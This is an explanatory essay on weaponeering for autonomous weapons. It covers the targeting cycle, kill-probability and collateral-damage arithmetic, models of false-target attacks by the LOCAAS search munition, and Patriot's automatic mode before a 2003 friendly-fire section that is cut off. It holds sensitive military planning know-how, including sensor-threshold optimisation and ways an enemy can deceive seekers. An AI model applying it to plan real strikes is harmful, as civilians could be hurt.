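# Weaponeering decisions for autonomous weapons: how assessment before a mission relates to behaviour during it

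## How militaries match a weapon to a target

Weaponeering is the military work of deciding which type of weapon, and how many, will produce a wanted effect on a given target. Weaponeers choose from the weapons a force already has. They work out what it would take to put a target such as a bridge, bunker or parked aircraft out of use, and estimate how likely that is to succeed.

Armed forces match weapons to targets as part of a longer procedure called targeting, in which they select targets, rank them and decide how to respond to each. NATO's guidance for commanders and their staffs, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), divides the procedure into six phases. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, writes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that some doctrines count the phases differently but the steps are essentially the same. She took part in targeting courses and wargames and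 spoke with more than fifty practitioners. She found that the cycle is less orderly in practice than in the manuals, with phases overlapping and work moving backwards as well as forwards.

To illustrate the phases, suppose an enemy has parked a truck-mounted air-defence radar beside a grain store at the edge of a small town. The radar finds aircraft for missile batteries some distance away. The nearest houses are 200 metres from the truck.

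### Six phases, one radar

The first phase is guidance. The North Atlantic Council, in which NATO's member governments sit, approves broad "target sets", here including the enemy's air defences, and sets the level of collateral damage permitted in the operation. The commander of the joint force then turns this direction into an objective that staff can observe and measure, for example that within a week allied aircraft can cross the province without coming under missile fire. Individual targets such as the truck have not yet been considered.

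In target development, the second phase, analysts identify the radar truck, locate it, describe it and establish what it does for the enemy. They study the whole air-defence network, because the radar matters only as far as the batteries depend on it. If a second radar covers the same sky, destroying this one gains little. A board under the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then checks the radar against the objective, the law and the rules of engagement. Valid targets go on one list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to attacking them. The radar might go on the restricted list with a note that crews may attack only at night, when nobody works in the grain store. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites.

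Weaponeering belongs to the third phase, capabilities analysis. The student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, divides this phase into four steps. Staff first identify the parts of the target whose loss would stop it working: the antenna, the electronics cabin and the generator. They then pair each part with a means of attack, which could be a guided bomb, an artillery rocket or electronic jamming. Next, they reject pairings that are not feasible, for instance because the force has no authority to use lethal weapons in the country where the target is located. Finally, they estimate the wanted and unwanted effects of the remaining pairings. The result is a recommended type, number and mix of weapons.

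In the fourth phase, the commander decides which targets to attack. Staff usually want several weaponeering solutions for each aim point (the exact spot where a weapon should arrive), ranked by effectiveness, because the best weapon may be scarce or already committed elsewhere. Targets tend to outnumber the means of attacking them, so planners draw a "cut line" across the ranked list of targets to show which ones the force will probably be able to attack. If the radar is on the approved list, the list serves as a formal order to the air, land or maritime command that will attack it. The commander can also cancel the attack at this point, particularly if staff have found no way to reduce the expected harm to civilians.

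The weaponeer is involved again in the fifth phase, mission planning and execution. Ekelhof describes tactical planners going through the earlier steps again in more detail, and NATO notes that the unit may repeat the weaponeering to fit the requirement to its resources. A squadron may hold a different bomb or fuze from the one headquarters had in mind. The Joint Targeting School says the unit's planners may also have newer or more specific performance figures for each weapon than the nominal ones headquarters uses. Repeating the weaponeering matters because the results are useful only if the crew delivers the weapon as the calculation assumed.

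Execution then follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The crew or its supporting sensors confirm that the truck is the radar and that it is still beside the grain store. NATO calls this check of function and location positive identification. The aircraft releases a weapon only after this check. Ekelhof observes that debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on the execution phase, but she argues that people exercise control over force throughout the cycle.

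After the attack, analysts assess what happened to the radar and whether the missile batteries can still detect targets, and they record any damage to the grain store and the houses. Operations staff examine how the munitions performed and may recommend a different fuze, tactic or weapon, which feeds directly into weaponeering for the next attack.

### The arithmetic

The Joint Targeting School defines weaponeering as determining the quantity of a specific type of lethal or nonlethal means that will create a desired effect on a given target. That quantity depends mainly on five inputs.

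The first input, target vulnerability, is how easily the target can be damaged. Fragments that would bounce off a tank will shred a radar antenna. Weapon effect is what the warhead produces at a given distance, mainly blast and fragments. Delivery accuracy is how far from the aim point weapons of this kind tend to land. Reliability is the chance that the weapon works at all. The last input, the damage wanted, is a choice, and it can change the answer more than any other input. Disabling the radar for a week takes much less damage than destroying the truck. The school's fuller list also includes enemy countermeasures and the weapon's trajectory.

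A simple model multiplies the parts together. Suppose a bomb works with probability 0.94, lands close enough with probability 0.8, and, having landed close enough, wrecks the antenna with probability 0.8. The product is about 0.6. Call this number *p*, the probability that one weapon succeeds. If the weapons succeed or fail independently of one another, then *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one succeeds is:

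P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

One bomb gives a 0.6 chance of blinding the radar, two give 0.84, and three give 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A commander who wants a 90 per cent chance therefore needs three bombs, and one who wants 95 per cent needs four. If the commander wants to destroy the whole truck, the last factor might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Then *p* drops to about 0.3, and a 90 per cent chance takes seven bombs.

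The weak assumption in this calculation is that each bomb succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the analysts have the wrong coordinates, in which case every bomb misses, and that with the right coordinates each bomb succeeds two times in three. A single bomb still succeeds with probability 0.6, but three bombs now succeed with probability 0.9 × (1 − (1/3)³), or about 0.87, compared with the 0.936 that the simple formula gives. Adding more bombs can't raise the probability above 0.9, because extra weapons make up for scatter and duds but not for a mistake that all the weapons share.

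### Where the numbers come from

In the United States, weaponeers get figures such as *p* for a radar truck from the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, because nobody can work them out from first principles on the eve of an attack. The manuals, which today are largely software, come from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which develops methods for predicting what munitions do. A weaponeer enters the target's size, shape and hardness and the altitude, speed and dive angle of the delivery. The program then calculates how much force will reach a stated level of damage, based on computer models, weapons trials and records from real operations.

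The US military uses these tools heavily. The testing office (DOT&E) of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reports on them every year. In *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, its report for fiscal year 2025, the office counted more than 500 strike packages that drew on the group's tools and data, and about 3,600 weapon uses across two campaigns in Yemen and the June 2025 strike on Iranian nuclear sites.

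NATO has no equivalent of its own and relies on its members for weaponeering and for the precise measurement of target coordinates. It acknowledges that technical data on a weapon typically stay with the states that use it, so a planner from one ally may have to judge the effects of another ally's bomb without those data.

Even with full access, the figures have limits, which the Joint Targeting School acknowledges. They are statistical averages over many repetitions of an event, so they do not predict what any single bomb will do. Each figure also applies only to a particular weapon and target under particular conditions, and the school cautions against using it in other circumstances, since a fairly small change can have a large effect on the estimate. If the radar's crew pushes up an earth bank around the truck overnight, the three-bomb estimate no longer applies. The estimates also do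 not account for whether the aircraft will survive long enough to release its bombs. Planners run separate attrition models for that, covering enemy defences, breakdowns and weather, and factor the result into the probability of damage.

### What else the weapon would hit

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before an attack, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Ekelhof remarks that people often confuse it with weaponeering. The two belong to the same phase and share much of their data, but planners use weaponeering to predict what will happen to the radar, and the collateral damage estimate to predict what will happen to the grain store, the houses and anyone inside them.

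NATO uses the US method, which the Joint Targeting School sets out in five levels. At level 1 an analyst checks whether the target also serves civilians, whether hitting it could release a chemical, biological or radiological hazard, and which civilian objects lie within a set distance. For the radar, those are the grain store and perhaps the first row of houses. The school considers this level the most important and most complex. At level 2 the analyst checks whether the risk from precision-guided weapons in general is acceptable with almost no restrictions on the crew. Level 3 covers particular combinations of delivery system, warhead and fuze, which level 4 refines further.

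In this case, improving the result of one calculation can worsen the result of the other. A fuze that delays the burst until the bomb has buried itself will send fewer fragments towards the houses, but also fewer into the antenna, so *p* falls and the attack may need more bombs.

If no combination brings the estimate down to "low", the analyst moves to level 5 and estimates casualties. Some targets always go to level 5, including those that also serve civilians and those with human shields present. A commander who approves a level 5 attack expects it to kill or injure civilians.

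The law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The estimate covers only the expected harm, and NATO holds that the commander must still judge whether that harm would be excessive, even when it falls within the level the Council has approved.

### Planned attacks, fleeting targets and self-defence

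In the example so far, the radar has been stationary and a large staff has studied it. NATO calls this deliberate targeting, which means attacking known, validated targets either at a scheduled time or "on call", where the action is prepared but its timing is not fixed.

Suppose the truck drives off the evening before the attack, and a drone spots it four hours later under a motorway bridge. Staff turn to dynamic targeting, which usually deals with the current 24 hours. They already know what the radar is and why it matters, so much of the second phase still applies. But they have to redo the weaponeering and the collateral damage estimate before the truck moves again, because both were made for the yard beside the grain store. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent class, NATO accepts that commanders may have to take a higher risk. The doctrine also recognises "combat engagement", for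 attacks so immediate that neither the deliberate nor the dynamic method is practical.

The procedure does not cover self-defence. When a missile is seconds from a ship, no board validates it as a target and no analyst counts the houses nearby. The law still applies, and Belgium entered a formal reservation about how a diagram in the 2021 doctrine depicted this. But Ekelhof writes that planning time shrinks and policy constraints fall away, and she leaves defensive systems out of her analysis for that reason. Automation has also gone furthest in these systems. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome can search for, track and engage incoming threats by themselves, and such defences have existed for decades. Nobody does weaponeering for each missile that Phalanx shoots at. Any human judgement comes earlier, when people decide where to place the system and when to switch it on.

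### When the weapon fixes the aim point

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers use "automated" and "autonomous" in different ways, and Ekelhof does not try to settle the difference. For weaponeering, the distinction that matters is fairly clear, and it is whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Many ordinary weapons steer themselves. A guided bomb, for example, corrects its own course as it falls, but towards a point that a person gave it.

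The June 2025 strike on Iran is a very precise example of the usual way to match a weapon to a target. US aircraft dropped 14 GBU-57s, 30,000-pound bombs designed to reach deep bunkers, on underground nuclear facilities. The Pentagon's testers concluded that the bombs "guided accurately to their aimpoints", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Accuracy is a sensible measure of success for such a weapon, but it presupposes that somebody had already chosen the aim points.

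An autonomous weapon works from a target profile instead, which is the set of sensor signs, such as shape, heat, radar signal or movement, that the weapon treats as a target. Suppose the force stops chasing the radar truck with aircraft and launches a small munition that can circle for hours over a square of countryside 20 kilometres on a side. Its profile is a radar signal in a certain frequency band with a certain pattern of pulses. When its receiver picks up a match, the munition dives at the source. The planners have chosen the munition, the area, the hours and the profile, but not the exact place it will strike.

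The earlier figure of 0.6 was for a bomb aimed at a known radar at known coordinates. For the circling munition, a planner also needs the chance that it passes within range of the radar, that the radar is transmitting at the time, and that the software classes the signal correctly. The assumption of independence also looks weaker, because ten munitions with the same software and profile may all respond to a misleading signal in the same way, much as three bombs with the same wrong coordinates all miss.

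The collateral damage estimate changes more. The analyst counted houses around one yard, but the estimate for a search weapon has to cover every place in the square where the munition might find a match, at any hour it might find one. By then, the real radar may be next to a clinic. The match may also be a false target, an object that the software misidentifies as a target. An attack on a false target can meet every measure in the effectiveness manuals, because the warhead works and hits exactly where the seeker pointed it, even if that is kilometres from anything the staff examined.

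Existing practice helps somewhat, because planners already put moving vehicles on target lists with a predicted location, which they update as sensors follow the vehicle. But with a conventional weapon, someone also confirms the target before release, which catches many of the prediction's errors. With the circling munition, people must finish their work before launch. Their pre-mission assessment, the judgement that a weapon is fit for a particular target, place and time, must therefore also deal with the errors that the final confirmation would have caught.

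The usual calculation takes the aim point as given because a person has chosen it. If the weapon instead chooses the aim point after launch, what do the people launching it need to assess beforehand, and what keeps the weapon's behaviour within what they assessed?

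## LOCAAS: calculating the risk that a searching munition attacks the wrong object

In the 1990s and 2000s the US Air Force funded the development of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying munition that would find its own targets. It never entered service. During the same years, officers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school, published methods for calculating before launch what such a weapon would probably attack.

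### The munition and its tests

According to the reference article *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, LOCAAS began in the mid-1990s as an anti-armour weapon for bombers and soon became a general-purpose one. The Air Force wanted it to hunt mobile missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and other ground vehicles. Defense Update's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System* describes a jet-powered munition 36 inches long, weighing about 90 pounds, with a range of more than 100 nautical miles. It would search from 750 feet at 200 knots for about half an hour. The programme's goal was for each munition to cover 50 square kilometres.

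The seeker was a laser radar, which measures the three-dimensional shape of objects below by sending out pulses of light and timing their return. Software compared that shape with stored models of vehicles, and the munition attacked if the match was good enough. Its target profile was therefore a shape, whereas the circling munition in the earlier example used a radar signal.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)* (1998), a notice to potential bidders, called for a seeker that could tell targets from non-targets in varied weather and terrain. Contractors were to carry the seeker over test ranges on an aircraft and score its reports, including against countermeasures. The pass marks were secret. The laboratory could hold back half of the test data for later use, presumably to check the software on scenes its developers had not seen. The accompanying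 *Supplemental Information Annex* lists four measures for the scored tests: how often the software reported a real target, the false target attack rate, the chance of a successful engagement, and the aiming error. The most important of these is the false target attack rate, which is the expected number of wrong attack decisions per square kilometre searched.

The flight tests that companies publicised were simpler. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that an early, unpowered version picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tanks. Lockheed Martin (2003) announced that the powered version had found the right vehicle among several "confuser" vehicles and photographed it with a camera fitted in place of the warhead. These flights showed that the parts worked together, but they provide little evidence about error rates. Software that mistakes a confuser for the target one time in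 ten would still make no mistakes in 59 per cent of tests with five confusers, though that error rate would be poor over 50 square kilometres of farmland.

The Air Force's commitment to full autonomy was uncertain. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the technology had become the service's top armament development priority, but that its future might depend on adding a "man-in-the-loop". On 21 October 2005 Lockheed Martin flew a version with a satellite link to an operator. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) says the operator used a map on a laptop to redirect the munition in flight from its planned search to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also order it to break off or abort. This flight was the last of five successful ones, one of them with a live warhead.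 Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled.

### A searcher with one shot

David Jacques taught at the institute and had earlier managed a demonstration programme for an autonomous search munition. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) builds on the fact that such a weapon destroys itself when it attacks. If it attacks the wrong object, its search ends and the real target survives.

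For a single munition looking for a single target, the chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

success = K × R × E

K, the kill probability, is the chance that an attack on the target destroys it, much as for a bomb. R, the correct-report probability, is the chance that the software recognises the target when the munition passes over it. E, the encounter probability, is the chance that the munition reaches the target. Planners don't need E for a bomb with good coordinates, but for a search munition it can be the smallest of the three probabilities.

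E depends on false targets, which for Jacques include every object that could fool the software, whether or not it does. Their effect comes down to one number, the false target attack rate, written α:

α = false targets per square kilometre × chance of attacking one when the munition meets it

The calculation assumes that false targets are scattered at random, independently of one another. If the ground is divided into very small patches, each of area da, the chance of a wrong attack in one patch is α da, so the chance of searching that patch without one is 1 − α da. Multiplying the chances of no wrong attack for all the patches in an area a gives e^(−αa), the chance that the munition searches the whole area without a wrong attack.

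Now put the target at random somewhere in a total area A. The chance that it lies in any given patch is da/A. The munition finds it there only if no false target has used up the munition on the way. Adding up all the patches gives:

E = (1/A) ∫₀ᴬ e^(−αa) da = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

E is the chance that the munition reaches the target's location, averaged over every place the target might be. It equals 1 when there are no false targets and shrinks as αA grows. αA is the number of wrong attacks the software would order over the whole area if the munition could continue after each one.

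Jacques's formula treats a wrong attack as a wasted munition. A planner also needs to know how likely a wrong attack is, and Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, supply the missing expression. Every flight ends with an attack on the target, an attack on something else, or no attack. The munition attacks the target with probability R × E. It attacks nothing only if the software fails to recognise the target, which has probability 1 − R, and also makes no mistake anywhere in the area, which has probability e^(−αA). Whatever remains is the chance of a wrong attack, W:

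W = 1 − R × E − (1 − R) × e^(−αA)

### Where civilian vehicles enter the calculation

The error rates in these formulas come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the software puts each kind of object into each class. The simplest matrix has two kinds of object, target and non-target. Jacques recommends splitting the non-targets by type so that a planner can estimate the expected harm to civilian vehicles in the area.

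Suppose the radar truck from the earlier example is now somewhere in 50 square kilometres of farmland. The figures below are invented.

| Object the munition meets | Software classes it as the radar truck | Software classes it as something else | Objects per km² | Wrong attacks per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar truck | 0.80 | 0.20 | one in the area | none |
| Civilian lorry | 0.015 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.015 |
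| Farm machine | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Shed, rock pile or other clutter | 0.005 | 0.995 | 4 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to α = 0.05. The columns on how the software classifies objects describe the weapon, and engineers can estimate them from test flights, although the rates may change in a new place. Testing the weapon cannot provide the densities, which describe the farmland.

Each type's share of α is also its share of the wrong attacks. Lorries contribute 0.015 of the 0.05, so three in ten wrong attacks would hit a lorry. The software is right about lorries 98.5 per cent of the time, but the search area contains about fifty of them.

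Jacques says the false target attack rate will be much lower for a Scud launcher in the desert than for a command van near a highway intersection. The launcher is large and odd-looking, and few things in a desert resemble it, while the van looks much like the rest of the traffic.

### The same weapon in two places

Suppose a planner considers the munition for two areas of 50 square kilometres. One is the farmland described above, with α = 0.05. The other has a fifth as many lorries, machines and sheds per square kilometre, so α = 0.01. The correct-report and kill probabilities are both 0.8 in each area.

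For the emptier country, αA is 0.5. The encounter probability is (1 − e^(−0.5)) / 0.5, or 0.787, and the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.787, about 50 per cent. For the farmland, αA is 2.5, so the encounter probability drops to 0.367 and the chance of success falls to just under 24 per cent. The table lists every outcome and includes a near-empty desert for comparison.

| Place | α per km² | Target destroyed | Target attacked but survives | Wrong object attacked | Nothing attacked |
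|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.001 | 62.4% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| Emptier country | 0.01 | 50.4% | 12.6% | 24.9% | 12.1% |
| Farmland | 0.05 | 23.5% | 5.9% | 69.0% | 1.6% |

The weapon is identical in all three rows. It attacks the wrong object in about one in 34 flights over the desert and in more than two in three over the farmland. Since three in ten of the wrong attacks over the farmland hit a lorry, each launch there has a 21 per cent chance of attacking one. An approval of the munition that doesn't specify a place would have to cover all three rows.

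Better target recognition helps little where false targets are common. Raising the correct-report probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds nearly 8 percentage points to success in the desert but only 3 over the farmland, because there the munition has usually attacked a false target before it reaches the truck.

The chance of success is higher when there are many valid targets. Suppose the farmland holds an armoured force averaging one vehicle per ten square kilometres, and any of these vehicles is a valid target. Jacques's formula for this case gives a 49 per cent chance of destroying one, about double the figure for the lone truck, but the chance of attacking the wrong object is still 38 per cent. A planner who looked only at the chance of success might judge this a good use of the weapon.

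### Searching less ground

Only the product αA appears in the formulas, so cutting the area has the same effect as cutting the false target attack rate. If analysts are certain that the radar truck is within a particular 10 square kilometres of the farmland, αA falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The munition then has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 25 per cent chance of a wrong attack, the same as in the emptier country.

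Analysts are rarely certain that the truck is inside the smaller box, so Jacques multiplies the encounter probability by the chance that it is. If the truck is outside, the munition has no correct target, and the chance that it attacks a wrong object is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance that the truck is in the box, the probability of success is 40 per cent and the probability of a wrong attack is 28 per cent. This is still far better than searching all 50 square kilometres.

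Drawing a smaller box without better information about the truck's location can reduce the chance of success. If the truck is equally likely to be anywhere in the 50 square kilometres, a box of 10 has a one in five chance of containing it, and success falls from 24 to 10 per cent. Wrong attacks also fall, from 69 to 36 per cent, but the number of wrong attacks for each attack on the truck rises from about 2.3 to 2.9. The smaller box improves the chance of success only if the planner is at least 47 per cent sure that the truck is inside it. A commander can specify the size of the box in an order, but the benefit depends mostly on intelligence about where the truck is.

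An operator with an abort button could lower α directly. Stopping four in five wrong attacks, and no correct ones, would reduce the farmland's rate from 0.05 to 0.01. But the operator would need evidence independent of the software, because someone who sees only the label "radar truck" cannot tell whether it is wrong. In the 2005 test, as SpaceWar describes it, the link carried the identification, location and time of each detected vehicle, along with the weapon's status.

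### From a planner's cap to a sensor threshold

The software's error rates depend partly on a threshold that somebody chooses. The software scores how closely an object matches the stored model, and the munition attacks if the score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the munition attack more real targets but also more false ones. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic, a curve showing the share of false targets accepted for each share of real targets recognised.

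Kish and colleagues use this trade-off to choose the weapon's threshold setting. The designer or mission planner states the highest acceptable chance of a wrong attack, and the calculation finds the threshold that makes an attack on the target as likely as possible within that limit.

The example has one real target placed at random in an area with about 25 false targets. If the software recognises a real target with probability *r*, it accepts a false one with probability *r* / (100 − 99*r*). The number 100 represents the quality of the sensor and software. A larger number would mean a lower probability of accepting a false target at the same *r*.

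With no cap on the probability of attacking a wrong object, the best threshold lets the software recognise the target 72 per cent of the time and accept about 2.5 per cent of false targets. The munition then attacks the target with probability 0.535 and a wrong object with probability 0.318. If the planner sets a cap of 0.2, the threshold has to rise until the software recognises the target only 56 per cent of the time and accepts about 1.3 per cent of false targets. The probability of attacking the target falls to 0.483.

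The cap reduces attacks on the target by about 5 percentage points and wrong attacks by about 12, so the share of flights that end with no attack rises from 15 per cent to 32 per cent. A planner counting munitions would consider those flights wasted, but avoiding wrong attacks on people such as lorry drivers in the area is the reason for having a cap.

*Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation by Kish (2005), shows how a staff might use the method. In its example, a commander wants to attack a target in a heavily defended area with a probability of success above 0.50, while keeping the probability of any wrong attack below 0.30. The analysts map the expected density of false targets and calculate thresholds that are stricter where false targets are denser. They do this for vehicles carrying one, two, three and five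 warheads, and find that no option meets both conditions. The assessment is useful because the commander learns before launching anything that they must accept more risk, accept a lower chance of success, or find another way to attack the target.

The threshold can also change during the flight. If wrong attacks carry no penalty, the best schedule lowers the threshold steadily and ends with what Kish and colleagues call a "go for broke" tactic, because a munition that finishes its search without attacking has achieved nothing. A cap on the risk of a wrong attack limits how far the threshold can fall, and a tight cap keeps it almost constant. In the example, varying the threshold improves the chance of attacking the target by at most 3.4 per cent over a fixed setting. That seems a small gain for a weapon that becomes more likely to mistake other objects for targets towards the end of its route,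 where people may also live.

A varying threshold helps far more when the planners know roughly where the target is but search much too large an area. In another of their examples, the munition searches a circle whose radius is ten times the standard deviation of the target's position. The target has about a 99 per cent chance of being in the innermost 9 per cent of the area. Without a cap on the probability of a wrong attack, the munition attacks the target with probability 0.615 and something else with probability 0.385. With a cap of 0.2 and a fixed threshold, the chance of attacking the target falls to 0.057, because the threshold must be so strict to keep wrong attacks under the cap over such a large area that the munition rarely recognises the target. A varying threshold avoids this by switching the sensor off once the munition is well away from the centre. A planner can get much the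 same result by drawing a smaller circle. With a radius of two standard deviations and a threshold that recognises the target 70 per cent of the time, their formula gives a 54 per cent chance of attacking the target and a 19 per cent chance of a wrong attack.

A cap of 0.2 is still a loose limit. It applies to each munition, so a force that launched twenty of them on separate searches at that limit would expect about four wrong attacks. The cap also counts all wrong attacks alike. Kish worries about the headlines if an autonomous weapon hit a school bus, but the dissertation's false targets include decoys and objects of little military value as well as non-combatants. With Jacques's more detailed confusion matrix, a planner could set a separate and much lower cap for buses and lorries, but the published optimisations do not do this.

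### Why a second munition may repeat the mistake

Jacques warns against applying the bomb planner's formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to several munitions that search the same ground. The formula would be correct only if the truck, the lorries and the sheds all moved to new random positions before each munition arrived. They stay where they are, so the second munition flies over the same lorry that the first one misidentified.

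In an example from Jacques, an area contains three types of false target. The software wrongly attacks type A 5 per cent of the time, type B 10 per cent and type C 20 per cent. Type A makes up 60 per cent of the objects, type B 10 per cent and type C 30 per cent. For an object of unknown type, the chance of a wrong attack is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is 0.10.

Suppose one munition has already mistaken an object for the target. Of every ten such mistakes, three involve type A, one type B and six type C, so the object is probably of type C, the type the software is most likely to mistake for the target. The chance that a second munition makes a mistake at the same object is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.145. If the first munition had correctly passed the object by, the chance would be 0.095.

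Not knowing the object's type is enough to raise the figure from 0.10 to 0.145. Two real munitions that fly the same path also image the same lorry from the same angle, under the same tree, and run the same software on nearly the same picture. Jacques expects high correlation in that case and advises planners to offset the paths or send munitions in from different directions. In Jacques's simulations with α = 0.05 and a kill probability of 0.8, apparently over an area larger than 50 square kilometres, two munitions succeeded 20 per cent of the time on the same path and 26 per cent on opposing paths.

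Munitions can also check each other's reports. Jacques simulated pairs in which neither munition could attack until the second had confirmed the first one's report. With α = 0.05 and a kill probability of 0.5, success rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Where false targets were rare and the warhead was effective, confirmation slightly reduced success, because the second munition sometimes rejected the real target. Dunkel's master's thesis, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2002), found a similar turning point for teams of eight. Teams that classified targets jointly killed fewer targets than independent munitions when the false target attack rate was below about 0.005 per square kilometre, and more as the rate rose.

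Jacques's gains from confirmation assume that the two munitions make errors independently, but the example with types A, B and C undermines that assumption. If the errors were independent, both munitions would be wrong about the same object 0.10 × 0.10 of the time, or 1 in 100. With the correlation, the rate is 0.10 × 0.145, which is nearly 50% higher, and it rises further if both munitions view the object from the same angle. Confirmation by a second munition running the same software is still useful, but less so than Jacques's calculation suggests.

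### What the planner would have to know

Kish and colleagues write that planners can take all the inputs from the sensor's specification and from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle (its list of units and equipment). That is doubtful for the false target attack rate, which Jacques calls the most critical factor in a search munition's success. An order of battle may list decoys and other military vehicles, but it won't show how many lorries will be on the roads on a market day. Jacques wants any serious study to test a range of values for the rate. In the worked example, a range from 0.01 to 0.05 gives a chance of a wrong attack between 25 and 69 per cent, which is too wide to be a useful estimate unless the planner can narrow it.

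The planner's cap on wrong attacks also fails if the density of false targets is underestimated. In the example from Kish and colleagues, the threshold that holds wrong attacks to 20 per cent assumes 25 false targets. If there are 50, the same threshold gives 35 per cent. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, sensibly concludes that planners in doubt should overestimate the density. The threshold will then be stricter than necessary and the munition will miss more targets, but the cap will hold. Rosario also suggests that planners might require a minimum ratio of sensor quality to the expected number of false targets, such as 4. The example with a sensor quality of 100 and 25 false targets only just meets that minimum, and without a cap it produces a wrong attack in almost a third of flights, so a planner would probably want a higher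 ratio.

The model also assumes that the target stays still, although the weapon was built to hunt mobile launchers. The munition sweeps each strip of ground once, so a truck that drives from an unsearched strip into a searched one is safe from it. If the truck leaves the area altogether, a wrong attack becomes more likely, because the munition goes on searching until something resembles a radar truck closely enough. In the farmland example, the chance rises from 69 to 92 per cent.

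The enemy can also change the numbers on purpose. Plywood radars would raise the density of false targets, and a canvas cover that made the real truck look like a lorry would lower the correct-report probability. Parking the truck among lorries would violate the assumption that false targets are scattered independently of the target, since the munition would meet most of them where it is looking for the truck. The Air Force Research Laboratory planned to test its seeker against countermeasures, so it knew about the problem, but a test covers only those that the testers thought of.

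Rosario recounts how two other students at the institute checked the mathematics. One ran a detailed computer simulation, and its results agreed closely with the formulas. The other drove a remote-controlled car with a camera past coloured shapes of different sizes, using the number of coloured pixels as the threshold, and reproduced the predicted behaviour. Both checks support the derivation, but they could not show whether lorries on a real battlefield are as numerous, or as randomly scattered, as a planner assumes. Dunkel describes a more worrying result from Daniel Gillen, an earlier student, who took the rules by which munitions decide whether to cooperate and tuned them for one set of battlefield conditions. The tuned rules generally did not work well in other conditions.

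More recent models do not necessarily treat wrong attacks more fully. *Smart Munitions Effectiveness Model* (Welling and Aguirre, 2024) describes a US Army program that simulates the whole sequence from firing an artillery round to killing a target. The program covers delivery errors, search patterns, detection, recognition and cooperation between munitions, and users can add false targets to the scene. It represents far more of the process than Jacques's product of three factors. But its published demonstration uses known groups of targets, the larger of which occupies a square 250 metres on a side, and sets the probability of recognition to 1 for every combination of munition and target. The results are the number of rounds needed to destroy 30 per cent of the targets and the cost of those rounds.

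Welling and Aguirre used fictional data and a simple case to explain the program, so their example isn't evidence that the Army ignores false targets in its real studies. Still, a planner would learn from those results what it costs to destroy the enemy's vehicles, but not what else the munitions might attack.

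## Patriot in 2003: an approved weapon in conditions its settings did not fit

LOCAAS never flew in combat, so nobody could compare its predicted mistakes with real ones. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, was used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. A battery has a radar, a control van with a small crew, and launchers. Like the Phalanx gun, it waits for threats to approach, and its computer applies settings that people chose earlier, sometimes years earlier.

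### Classes and modes

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky, and the computer assigns each track to a class. Two classes mattered in 2003: tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that arc up and fall on their targets, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. The computer recognises both mainly by how they fly. The criteria it uses to recognise them form Patriot's target profile, as the stored vehicle shapes did for LOCAAS.

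The computer also checks whether the object replies to a coded signal from the battery, as a friendly aircraft's transponder should. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail and batteries sometimes lack the right codes.

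The crew's next step depends on the operating mode. Hawley, a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main criticism of automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

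Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning bombers. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on that mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

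### The Tornado, 23 March

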